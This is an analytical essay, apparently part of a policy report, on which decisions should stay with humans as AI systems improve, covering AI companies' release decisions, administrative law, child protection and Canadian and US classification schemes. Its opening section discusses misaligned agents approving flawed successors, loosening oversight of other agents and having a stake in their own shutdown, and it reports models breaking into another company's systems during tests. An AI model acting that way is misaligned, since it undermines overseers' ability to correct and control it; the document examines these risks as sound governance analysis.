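Pistillo and colleagues want to know which decisions companies will keep with humans however capable AI agents become. Their main reason is that nobody can yet show that these agents are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. A misaligned agent could approve a successor with the same fault, which could then approve another. Greater capability would make this risk worse, but good enough evidence of alignment would remove the concern. Because the concern is about reliability, a company could justifiably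 reserve fewer decisions for humans as the evidence improved.

Humans should keep some decisions longer than others. People can probably notice and stop a small experiment that an agent wrongly approves, but if the agent wrongly loosens the oversight of other agents, people become less likely to notice the next mistake as well. An agent also shouldn't decide whether to shut itself down until there is very good evidence that it has no stake in the answer.

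### Trusting AIs and letting them decide

Some people who plan for advanced AI distinguish between handing over trust and handing over decisions. We hand over trust when we rely on AI systems not to do us serious harm, even though they could. We hand over decisions when the systems choose what happens, even if a human formally approves each choice.

Trusting AI agents is different from letting them make decisions. If agents write nearly all the code that trains a company's next model, the company is trusting them not to hide a flaw in that code, even if people make every decision about the release. By contrast, an agent on a sealed-off computer might choose which of two harmless experiments to run, a decision that requires hardly any trust.

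Critics find the idea of handing over trust unclear. Shareholders rely on employees who could ruin the company if they all acted together, but nobody says the shareholders have given up control. It may be more useful to ask what checks the agents face, and whether one AI system does everything or several rival ones watch each other. That seems right, and handing over trust is best treated as a matter of degree. Still, the idea shows a limit of the proposed lists, because a company could reserve every major decision for humans while depending more and more on agents it can't vouch for.

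Trustworthiness alone doesn't justify handing decisions to an AI. A charity's board might turn down an honest, obedient manager because she takes bigger risks than it wants. Similarly, an aligned agent might truthfully report that releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident and would speed up medical research by a year. Whether to accept that risk is partly a question of values, and the people who would bear it might reasonably disagree with both the agent and the company.

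### Whether executives have the right to decide

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that an earlier Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company said that a model at this level needed stronger safeguards. If those safeguards were inadequate, even a water company in Portugal that had never bought anything from OpenAI could be harmed. The risk to outsiders is real, since OpenAI's models had already broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal tests (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

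The Portuguese company's customers never authorised OpenAI to take risks with their water. They could make this complaint whether an AI system or a human chief executive approved the release, since her shareholders' permission to risk their money doesn't entitle her to risk other people's water. The complaint is about legitimacy and would remain even if she and the AI system were both perfectly accurate, so requiring a human to sign doesn't address it.

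Every company imposes some risk on strangers. Carmakers don't ask each pedestrian for permission, but pedestrians have had some say through the representatives who set safety rules for cars. A company that releases a powerful model under similar public rules would have a much better claim to the right to do so, whether a person or an AI system made the final choice within those rules.

AI companies partly accept this. OpenAI has asked for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and for governments to help control the pace of development. Anthropic wants a way for companies in several countries to slow down or pause together. It argues that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead and would not create the missing public deliberation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is probably true, but the argument also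 lets each company keep developing AI while it waits for the others.

OpenAI has shown that a company can slow down temporarily on its own. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The decision seems sensible, but OpenAI could have decided otherwise, and it alone would choose when to resume.

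National laws would solve only part of the problem, because the US Congress doesn't represent people in Portugal. An international agreement would do better, though governments may take years to reach one. In the meantime, a human executive is easier to hold accountable than an AI system, but that accountability gives outsiders no say before a disaster.

A better argument for keeping many humans in AI companies is that employees can object to decisions or warn the public. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Pistillo and colleagues cite among recent calls to control the speed of development. A company run by AI agents would have few such employees, and one executive's final approval can't replace them.

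### Lessons from administrative law

Governments have long delegated decisions to experts they don't fully understand or trust. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) examines how American law handles this. An environmental agency, for example, knows more about air pollution than Congress or the courts do, and it may start to serve the industry it regulates. The law still lets the agency act, but within limits that could also suit AI systems.

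Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a very important question. Telling an AI system to "release the model if the benefits outweigh the risks" would leave almost the whole decision to the system. "Don't release a model that is less honest than its predecessor" is narrower, and people could check whether the system had followed it. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law that gives it power. By the same reasoning, an AI system shouldn't decide how far its own authority extends.

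Second, courts make agencies give their true reasons and consider all the evidence, even when judges can't tell whether the result is right. Caputo thinks researchers may eventually be able to verify an AI system's reasons better than a judge can verify an official's, by examining its internal workings. That is possible, but for now a company should treat an AI system's stated reasons as a useful check on its decision, not as proof of how the system reached it.

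Agencies also have to let the public comment on proposed rules, and Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider human input too. That input could include facts the AI company lacks. The water company, for instance, might know that its pumps run on software nobody can update quickly.

Caputo would divide the work on these decisions between AI systems and humans. An AI system could research and propose a threshold for when a model needs full safety tests, and an accountable human would accept or reject it. The system could have more freedom in choosing which risks testers focus on, as long as it explained its choices and a human approved any very large change. This is a good division because a poor choice of tests is easier to correct than a threshold that lets a dangerous model skip full testing.

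Comparing AI companies to government agencies has an important weakness. An agency gets its power from an elected Congress, which can take it back. An AI company can delegate to its agents only the authority it has, and no legislature gave it authority over the Portuguese water supply. Careful delegation rules could make the company's decisions more reliable and easier to inspect, but they can't give it authority it doesn't have.

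### The case for handing over most decisions

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that we should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, including those of governments. He thinks future AI systems could be wiser and kinder than people and could decide much faster. He wants them to reflect on moral arguments and change their values when they find good reasons, because AI systems made to keep our present values forever would also keep our moral mistakes. Nearly every past society has done things that now seem terrible, and he thinks ours probably does too.

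Adelstein would not hand power to AI systems yet. He wants strong evidence that they are aligned, good at philosophy, consistent, and willing to keep revising their values. He also wants them to succeed at lower-stakes work first, such as running a company. Running a furniture maker might be a fair trial, but an AI company would be a bad place to start because its release decisions could affect everyone.

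Adelstein's case rests partly on how much he thinks is at stake. He guesses that a world run on a good compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that the default, a future nobody steers, would have less than a tenth of that. So if the best world is worth 100, the default is worth less than 1. On those numbers, even a 2% chance of the best world and a 98% chance of a worthless one would beat the default, because 0.02 × 100 = 2. Adelstein doesn't recommend such a gamble, and a failed handoff could be much worse than worthless, but his guesses could be used to justify one even though nobody can check them.

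Many people would prefer to keep a human veto in case the AI system makes a mistake. Adelstein replies that giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make Carlsen play worse. This is the problem of false overrides again, and Adelstein is right that it would get worse as the systems improved. But people don't agree on what a good future would be, as they do on what counts as winning at chess, and a system that reasons very well could still have the wrong aim.

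It would also be hard to tell whether an AI system had become better at ethics than we are. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers, and requiring systems from several companies to agree on a plan before the systems get power. Agreement would make it harder for one company to impose its interests, but it would be weaker evidence that the plan was right, because the systems may have learned from much the same text, like the chatbots on the mock jury. In a podcast with Adelstein, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could improve their philosophy well enough by evaluating themselves, according to a summary by Forethought, the research group that published Adelstein's essay.

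Others object that a handover might be impossible to reverse. Adelstein answers that human control can also lead to permanent mistakes, and he sees no obvious reason why starting with humans and perhaps switching to AI is safer than the opposite. One reason is that people who keep power can still hand it over later if the evidence improves, but people who give it up now can get it back only if the AI systems agree or can't resist, and misaligned systems are the least likely to agree. Adelstein does say that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. That would work only if enough people still knew how to govern after years of leaving it to AI.

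The objection about consent is the hardest for Adelstein to answer. He points out that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and suspects that democracy is valuable mainly for its results. But voters choose their representatives and can remove them at the next election. As a compromise, he also suggests that humans keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This would protect most of what people now care about, although somebody would still have to agree to it on humanity's behalf.

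His most original reply is that almost all future minds may be digital. If they can be happy or suffer, excluding them from politics would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would, and giving them votes would eventually put them in charge by democratic means. If such minds exist, their interests surely matter, but a company that can copy a mind a million times could create a million voters overnight and win almost any election. People would have to decide who gets a vote, and who may create new voters, before any company could do this.

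## How to sort a new decision

Far more officials will have to decide whether software may allocate school places or approve building permits than whether digital minds get a vote. The eight cases are a useful guide to these smaller decisions because the same reasons for requiring a human tend to recur.

### The eight cases compared

| Decision | Does an objection pass the perfect-system test? | Whose right or authority? | Can they waive it? | What would end the need for a human? |
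|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electing a government | Yes: nobody authorised the result | Each voter | Not in favour of a program, though some countries allow a human proxy | For voting, nothing; for counting, accurate machines and a record voters can check |
| A jury's verdict | Disputed: citizens should judge one another | The defendant and the community | The defendant sometimes can | A law letting defendants freely choose AI, if the community has no separate claim |
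| Sentencing and arbitration | Disputed for punishment and new law; mostly no for private disputes | The defendant, the public or the two parties | The parties to a private dispute can | For private disputes, real consent and an accurate system |
| Benefits and credit | Yes: an agency needs legal authority and must not mislead people about who decided | Parliament and the claimant | Parliament can grant the authority | A law, an honest notice, low error rates and a working appeal |
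| Lethal force and nuclear launch | Yes: soldiers could no longer refuse orders, and someone must choose whether to retaliate | The public and its leaders | Leaders can give some orders in advance | For a ship's gun, tight limits; for nuclear launch, nothing in sight |
| Driving | Only about the rules: how much risk is acceptable | The public | Not applicable | Low crash rates on each type of road |
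| Diagnosis and prescribing | Yes: the patient must agree | The patient | She can accept or refuse treatment | For the doctor's check, low error rates in each group of patients |
| Releasing an AI model | Yes: outsiders never agreed to the risk | The people at risk | Only through their governments | Public rules on release, and good evidence that AI agents are aligned |

Every row has at least one objection that passes the test or might pass it, so we can't tell from the test alone whether a human has to decide. For example, an adult patient has a nearly absolute right to refuse a cream, but software can still choose which cream to offer her.

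A more useful question is what would resolve the objection. A new law would have resolved the objection to Robodebt, but no law or safety standard would resolve the objection to the predicted election.

### A procedure for new decisions

Anyone with a new decision to sort can work through six steps:

1. Divide the decision into parts that different people or systems could handle.
2. List the objections to letting a system decide each part, and apply the perfect-system test to each objection.
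3. If an objection passes, name the person or public whose claim it is.
4. Ask whether consent, an appeal to a human or a publicly set rule would satisfy that claim. If nothing else would, a human must decide that part, and usually a particular human.
5. For every other part, compare the error rates with and without human review, separately for each condition.
6. State who may change the classification, and on what evidence.

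The first step is to look separately at each activity the decision involves. American officials already do this when they decide which government work contractors may do. *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (Office of Federal Procurement Policy, 2011) advises agencies to take this approach because a single function can include some activities that only officials may perform and others that anyone may.

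The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI seem to take the opposite approach. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the guidelines treat connected AI systems as a whole, so that companies can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules. Both approaches make sense. Splitting a decision shows who has to make each part. But errors in one part can cause errors in the next, so an agency also has to measure reliability across the whole chain.

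The third step is to give a name, because "a human" is often the wrong answer. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, is a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that such a board can make moderation less arbitrary but can't justify Meta's power over public debate. If the complaint about that power belongs to the public, no human Meta appoints can satisfy it.

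For the fourth step, Abiri offers useful remedies: rules made in institutions that the public already recognises, reasons that people can follow, and a credible second look. An agency needn't explain every output if it publishes stable principles and sends people a short, plain-language letter about serious decisions. None of this requires a human to make the original decision.

Abiri, however, uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful. That belief can be wrong. Chen's participants, for example, were wrong if they thought a judge's cursory signature gave an algorithm authority.

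An appeal to a human is also enough only if the person affected can bear the decision while she waits for the outcome, as she could with a refused parking permit but not with an execution.

### Removing a child from a family

Taking a child from her parents is one of the most serious things a government does in peacetime, and software is already used in the process. English law is a convenient example because it separates the stages fairly clearly.

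A child welfare case often starts with a phone call from a teacher or neighbour, and somebody has to decide whether to investigate. Green lists this decision among those for which governments already use predictive models. The tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives each call a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years.

Software that chooses which calls to follow up could miss children in danger, and it could send investigators to poor families too often because public agencies hold more records about them. A system that identified children in danger perfectly would avoid both problems, but Allegheny's tool predicts which children will be removed from their homes. If courts had been too quick to remove poor children, a tool that predicted removals perfectly would repeat that mistake.

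Families might also object that they never agreed to let the county search their records. A public rule about which records the county may use, and for what, would address most of that objection. Whether a human should check the scores then depends on the errors they might contain, and the answer can differ between families.

Suppose the county gets 1,000 calls about families it has long records on and 1,000 about families who have just moved there. The software is wrong about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second. A reviewer corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct results.

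| | Families with long records | New families |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 20 | 160 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 10 | 80 |
| Correct results the reviewer spoils | 49 | 42 |
| Change in total errors | +39 | −38 |

Over all 2,000 calls, the reviewer corrects 90 errors and makes 91, so she seems to be wasting her time. If she reviewed only the new families, she would prevent 38 errors. These figures count every error equally, but missing a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary visit. The review formula from the medical case accounts for this difference, and it might lead the county to check every call the software would dismiss, whether or not the family is new.

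Next, a social worker visits the home. Software can summarise the family's medical and school records for her, but she can notice an empty fridge or a child who goes quiet when the stepfather comes in. The main reason to send a person is to collect evidence that the records don't contain. If the danger is urgent, the police can take the child somewhere safe for up to 72 hours without a court order.

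The council may then apply for a care order. The court first has to establish the facts, such as whether a fall could have caused a broken arm. Parents should be able to challenge the evidence, but they have little reason to prefer that a human read the X-ray if a machine would read it more accurately.

The court must also decide whether the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because of the care she is getting. Judges have interpreted "likely" to mean a real possibility that a court can't sensibly ignore, which can be well below 50%. Even an ideal forecast might give only a probability, such as a 10% chance that a child will be seriously injured. Somebody still has to judge whether that is enough to justify taking her away.

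If it is enough, the court has to decide whether removal would be better for her than help at home. She may be safer in foster care but lose her brothers, her school and the language her family speaks. Parliament has listed factors for courts to consider, including the child's wishes, but it couldn't say in advance how much each should count in every family.

The objection to letting a machine make the order therefore seems to pass the test. The decision also meets all four of Engin and colleagues' criteria for decisions that governments can't delegate. The child and her parents have a claim to a judge who takes responsibility for the decision. Parents can agree to let a council look after their child, and can normally take her back when they like, but they can't waive her interests in a disputed case. An appeal isn't enough either, since a small child might spend months with strangers before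 a judge heard it.

Huq might reply that the child is owed the best outcome and has little interest in who chooses it. This serious objection makes the case for a human weaker here than in voting. But it holds only if there is a best outcome and we could know that a system had found it, and in close cases reasonable people who agree on all the facts will still disagree about the order.

So a judge should make the order herself. She could use software to check a timeline or find a missing medical report. But she shouldn't see a score like Allegheny's, which predicts what courts will do, because following it would mean deferring to a forecast of her own decision.

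After the order, software could reasonably watch for signs that the parents have recovered, and alert their lawyer that it may be time to ask for the child back. Any families the software missed could still apply without it.

### What three official schemes measure

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts the federal government's automated decisions into four levels by impact. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible. A system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

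The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers even software that only gives an officer a score or a summary. It says the directive does not cover software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. A department might have described Robodebt's averaging as applying such a rule, but the averaging replaced the rule in the law.

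Departments find their level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points and questions about impact for 52. Only one question, worth 8 points, covers the type of decision. Level III starts just above half the total. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show that a machine-learning tool for managing the Employment Insurance workload scored only 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it in Level I.

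A department with strong safeguards, such as good data checks and privacy protection, can deduct 15% from its risk score. For a system that scores 95 points (56%), the deduction lowers the score to 80.75 points (48%). This moves the system from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Dropping that requirement is reasonable if the human is there to catch errors, but not if the person affected has a right to a human decision, because better privacy protection doesn't remove that right.

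Under the instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they can't answer, so a department can end up at a lower level because it knows less about its system. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns more generally that errors in such scores, and misreadings of them, can themselves create risks.

The American test for "inherently governmental" functions is closer to sorting by legitimacy. Under the policy letter on contractors, only federal employees may perform a function that exercises the sovereign powers of the United States, such as arresting people or sentencing them to prison. This applies however little discretion the function involves and however well a contractor could perform it. A function that involves choosing a course of action for the government is also reserved for federal employees, unless existing policies limit the choice and officials oversee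 it. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act draws a similar line based on discretion.

However, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy wrote the test to separate officials from contractors, and wanted decisions to come from people "ultimately accountable to the President". Software that an agency runs itself is neither an official nor a contractor, so the test doesn't directly cover it. The list of reserved functions also includes awarding federal contracts, a task that Albania wants to give to software. The main reasons to keep a human in that role are the risks of errors and corruption.

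The American test is most useful for AI where it deals with nominal review. A contractor may draft and recommend, but its work must not be so close to the final product that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. Agencies must consider whether officials have enough time and expertise to judge independently. If Nevada applied this standard to its AI-drafted benefit rulings, it would have to show that referees do more than sign them.

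The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by area of use. A system counts as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, according to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* from the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't require a human to make the decision.

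### Where impact and legitimacy disagree

Ranking decisions by impact can badly underrate people's claim to make them. People have a stronger claim to cast their own votes than to make any other decision, but a questionnaire about impact and reversibility would probably rank a single vote near the bottom. One ballot among a million almost never changes who wins, and voters can replace the winner a few years later.

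Emergency braking would rank near the top for impact, since a mistake can kill someone. A rule that reserved high-impact decisions for humans would then require a person to approve each use of the brakes, and people would die because of the delay.

The two methods often agree, partly because governments do their most serious harm through coercion, which raises questions of authority as well as accuracy. Removing a child from their family, for example, would rank high on either method. But the agreement makes it easy to miss that the reasons differ, and the difference matters once the software improves.

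Impact is still the right measure of how much care to take. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, advises organisations to match oversight to risk, with more formal and robust checks where people's rights are at greater risk. This is sensible advice for the fifth step, where the harm an error could do determines how much checking is justified, but it can't replace the third and fourth steps. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in a 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. These figures don't show how many of the 445 would still need a human if the AI made no errors, or how many of the other 3,166 would.

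### A limit or a weight

Honouring a real claim to a human decision may cause a long delay. A long enough delay can outweigh the claim if the claim is one consideration among others, but not if it is an absolute limit.

Imagine a family court that receives 1,000 removal cases a year. In 100 of them, the child is living at home with a 2% chance of serious injury each month. Families wait ten months for a judge, but an equally accurate AI system could decide every case within one month.

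Over ten months, each child in danger has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% chance of serious injury, so about 18 of the 100 are injured. With the AI system, about two are. Insisting on judges therefore leads to about 16 more serious injuries, or about one for every 60 families who get a human decision.

Anyone who treats the claim as absolute has to accept those injuries. This is very hard to defend, especially since the injured children are among the people the human judge is supposed to respect. It seems more reasonable here to weigh the claim against the injuries, even though nobody can say exactly how many injuries a human decision is worth.

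But the comparison is unfair to judges, because it assumes the court would keep hearing cases in their present order. An AI system accurate enough to replace the judge could also identify the 100 children in danger. If she heard those cases within a month, about two children would be injured, the same as if the AI decided everything. The judge would do the same amount of work in a different order, and the other 900 families would wait about eleven months instead of ten. That is still bad for them, so the court should also hire more judges, but keeping a human this way does much less harm than keeping one with the present queue. Anyone who wants to remove a human because of delay should therefore compare the AI with the best arrangement that keeps the human.

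The law already treats the judge's authority over children partly as something to weigh against other concerns. The police can act without a court for up to 72 hours because waiting for one might be dangerous, but they can't make a permanent order, however long the court backlog gets.

Voting comes closer to being a decision that must stay with humans even in an emergency. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament kept postponing it during the Second World War, but Parliament didn't let anyone else cast the public's votes. It is hard to think of an emergency that would justify counting predicted votes instead of real ones, unless a country could never hold an election again.

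Lawmakers also have a practical reason to write some of these claims into law as limits, even if they are really weights. The government that wants to automate a decision often controls how long people wait for a human to make it. It can underfund the family courts for ten years and then point out, correctly, that children are suffering while they wait for a hearing. A firm rule makes the government pay for judges. The rule should probably still allow temporary measures in an emergency, with a date by which a human must hear the case.

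### Two sorting errors

Accurate software can lead people to automate a non-delegable decision, probably gradually. For example, a county might start by using software to score phone calls and find that the scores are good. It then gives judges a recommended order in each case, and they agree with 98% of the recommendations. Eventually someone in the finance department asks why families have to wait for a hearing that almost never changes the result.

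Good evidence supports each step, and no accuracy test would reveal the mistake, because the results may well improve. The best protection is to write down why the decision needs a human before introducing the software. If the reason is that parents are owed a judge who takes responsibility, a 98% agreement rate between the software and the judge doesn't meet that obligation.

The opposite error is to keep a human who makes results worse, such as the reviewer who corrects 10 scores and spoils 49. Her county may never notice, because the software's mistakes make the news while hers look like ordinary professional judgment. Canada's directive could lead to the same error, because it requires a human at Levels III and IV whether or not that person improves the decisions.

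Recording what reviewers change, and how those cases turn out, would identify many such reviewers. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for consultation, proposed that departments document human overrides and use them to find problems. The draft seems to treat overrides mainly as signs that the software is wrong, but departments could also use the same records to find reviewers' mistakes.

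Green's proposal to make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it would prevent a lot of careless automation, but it requires evidence only for the algorithm, not for the human process it would replace. Continuing to rely on unaided social workers is also risky if nobody has measured how often they miss a child in danger.

When it is unclear which error is more likely, keeping the human for a fixed period is usually safer, because an agency can remove a reviewer in an afternoon but may need years to train new judges. That argument is weaker when the delay or the reviewer's mistakes do permanent harm, as they can in child protection.

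### Who may change the classification

Both errors become more likely if the agency that saves money by automating a decision also classifies it. Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires and can change the resulting level only by completing a new questionnaire. The 2023 directive requires approval from a department's most senior official at Level III and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV. These approvals partly compensate for self-scoring, but a department that scores itself too low does not have to seek them.

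The American government consulted the public before it settled its test for contractors. More than 30,350 people and organisations responded, about 30,000 of them with the same form letter asking for a wider definition. The final version added all combat to the list of reserved functions, and GSA (2025) kept the policy letter containing the test when it overhauled the procurement rules. Courts may have less influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* notes that even if a judge declared a function inherently governmental, the executive could sometimes still contract it out.

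It would be better to give different people power over the two kinds of classification. An agency could reduce reliability-based oversight on its own if an outside auditor confirmed the error rates, and would have to restore it if they rose, as California did with Waymo on freeways. If someone has a right to a human decision-maker, only a legislature should be able to remove that human, and only within constitutional limits. But if the right belongs to one person who can waive it, such as a party to an arbitration, that person should decide whether to waive it in their own case.

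Software updates also need a rule, because an agency can use them to change how a decision is made without reclassifying it. Caputo proposes that a big enough change to a model should count as amending the rule it applies, and so require a new public process. An update that only made Allegheny's tool run faster wouldn't need one, but an update that led it to treat missed school as a sign of neglect would, since it could send investigators to hundreds of families the county would previously have left alone. Caputo also proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions.
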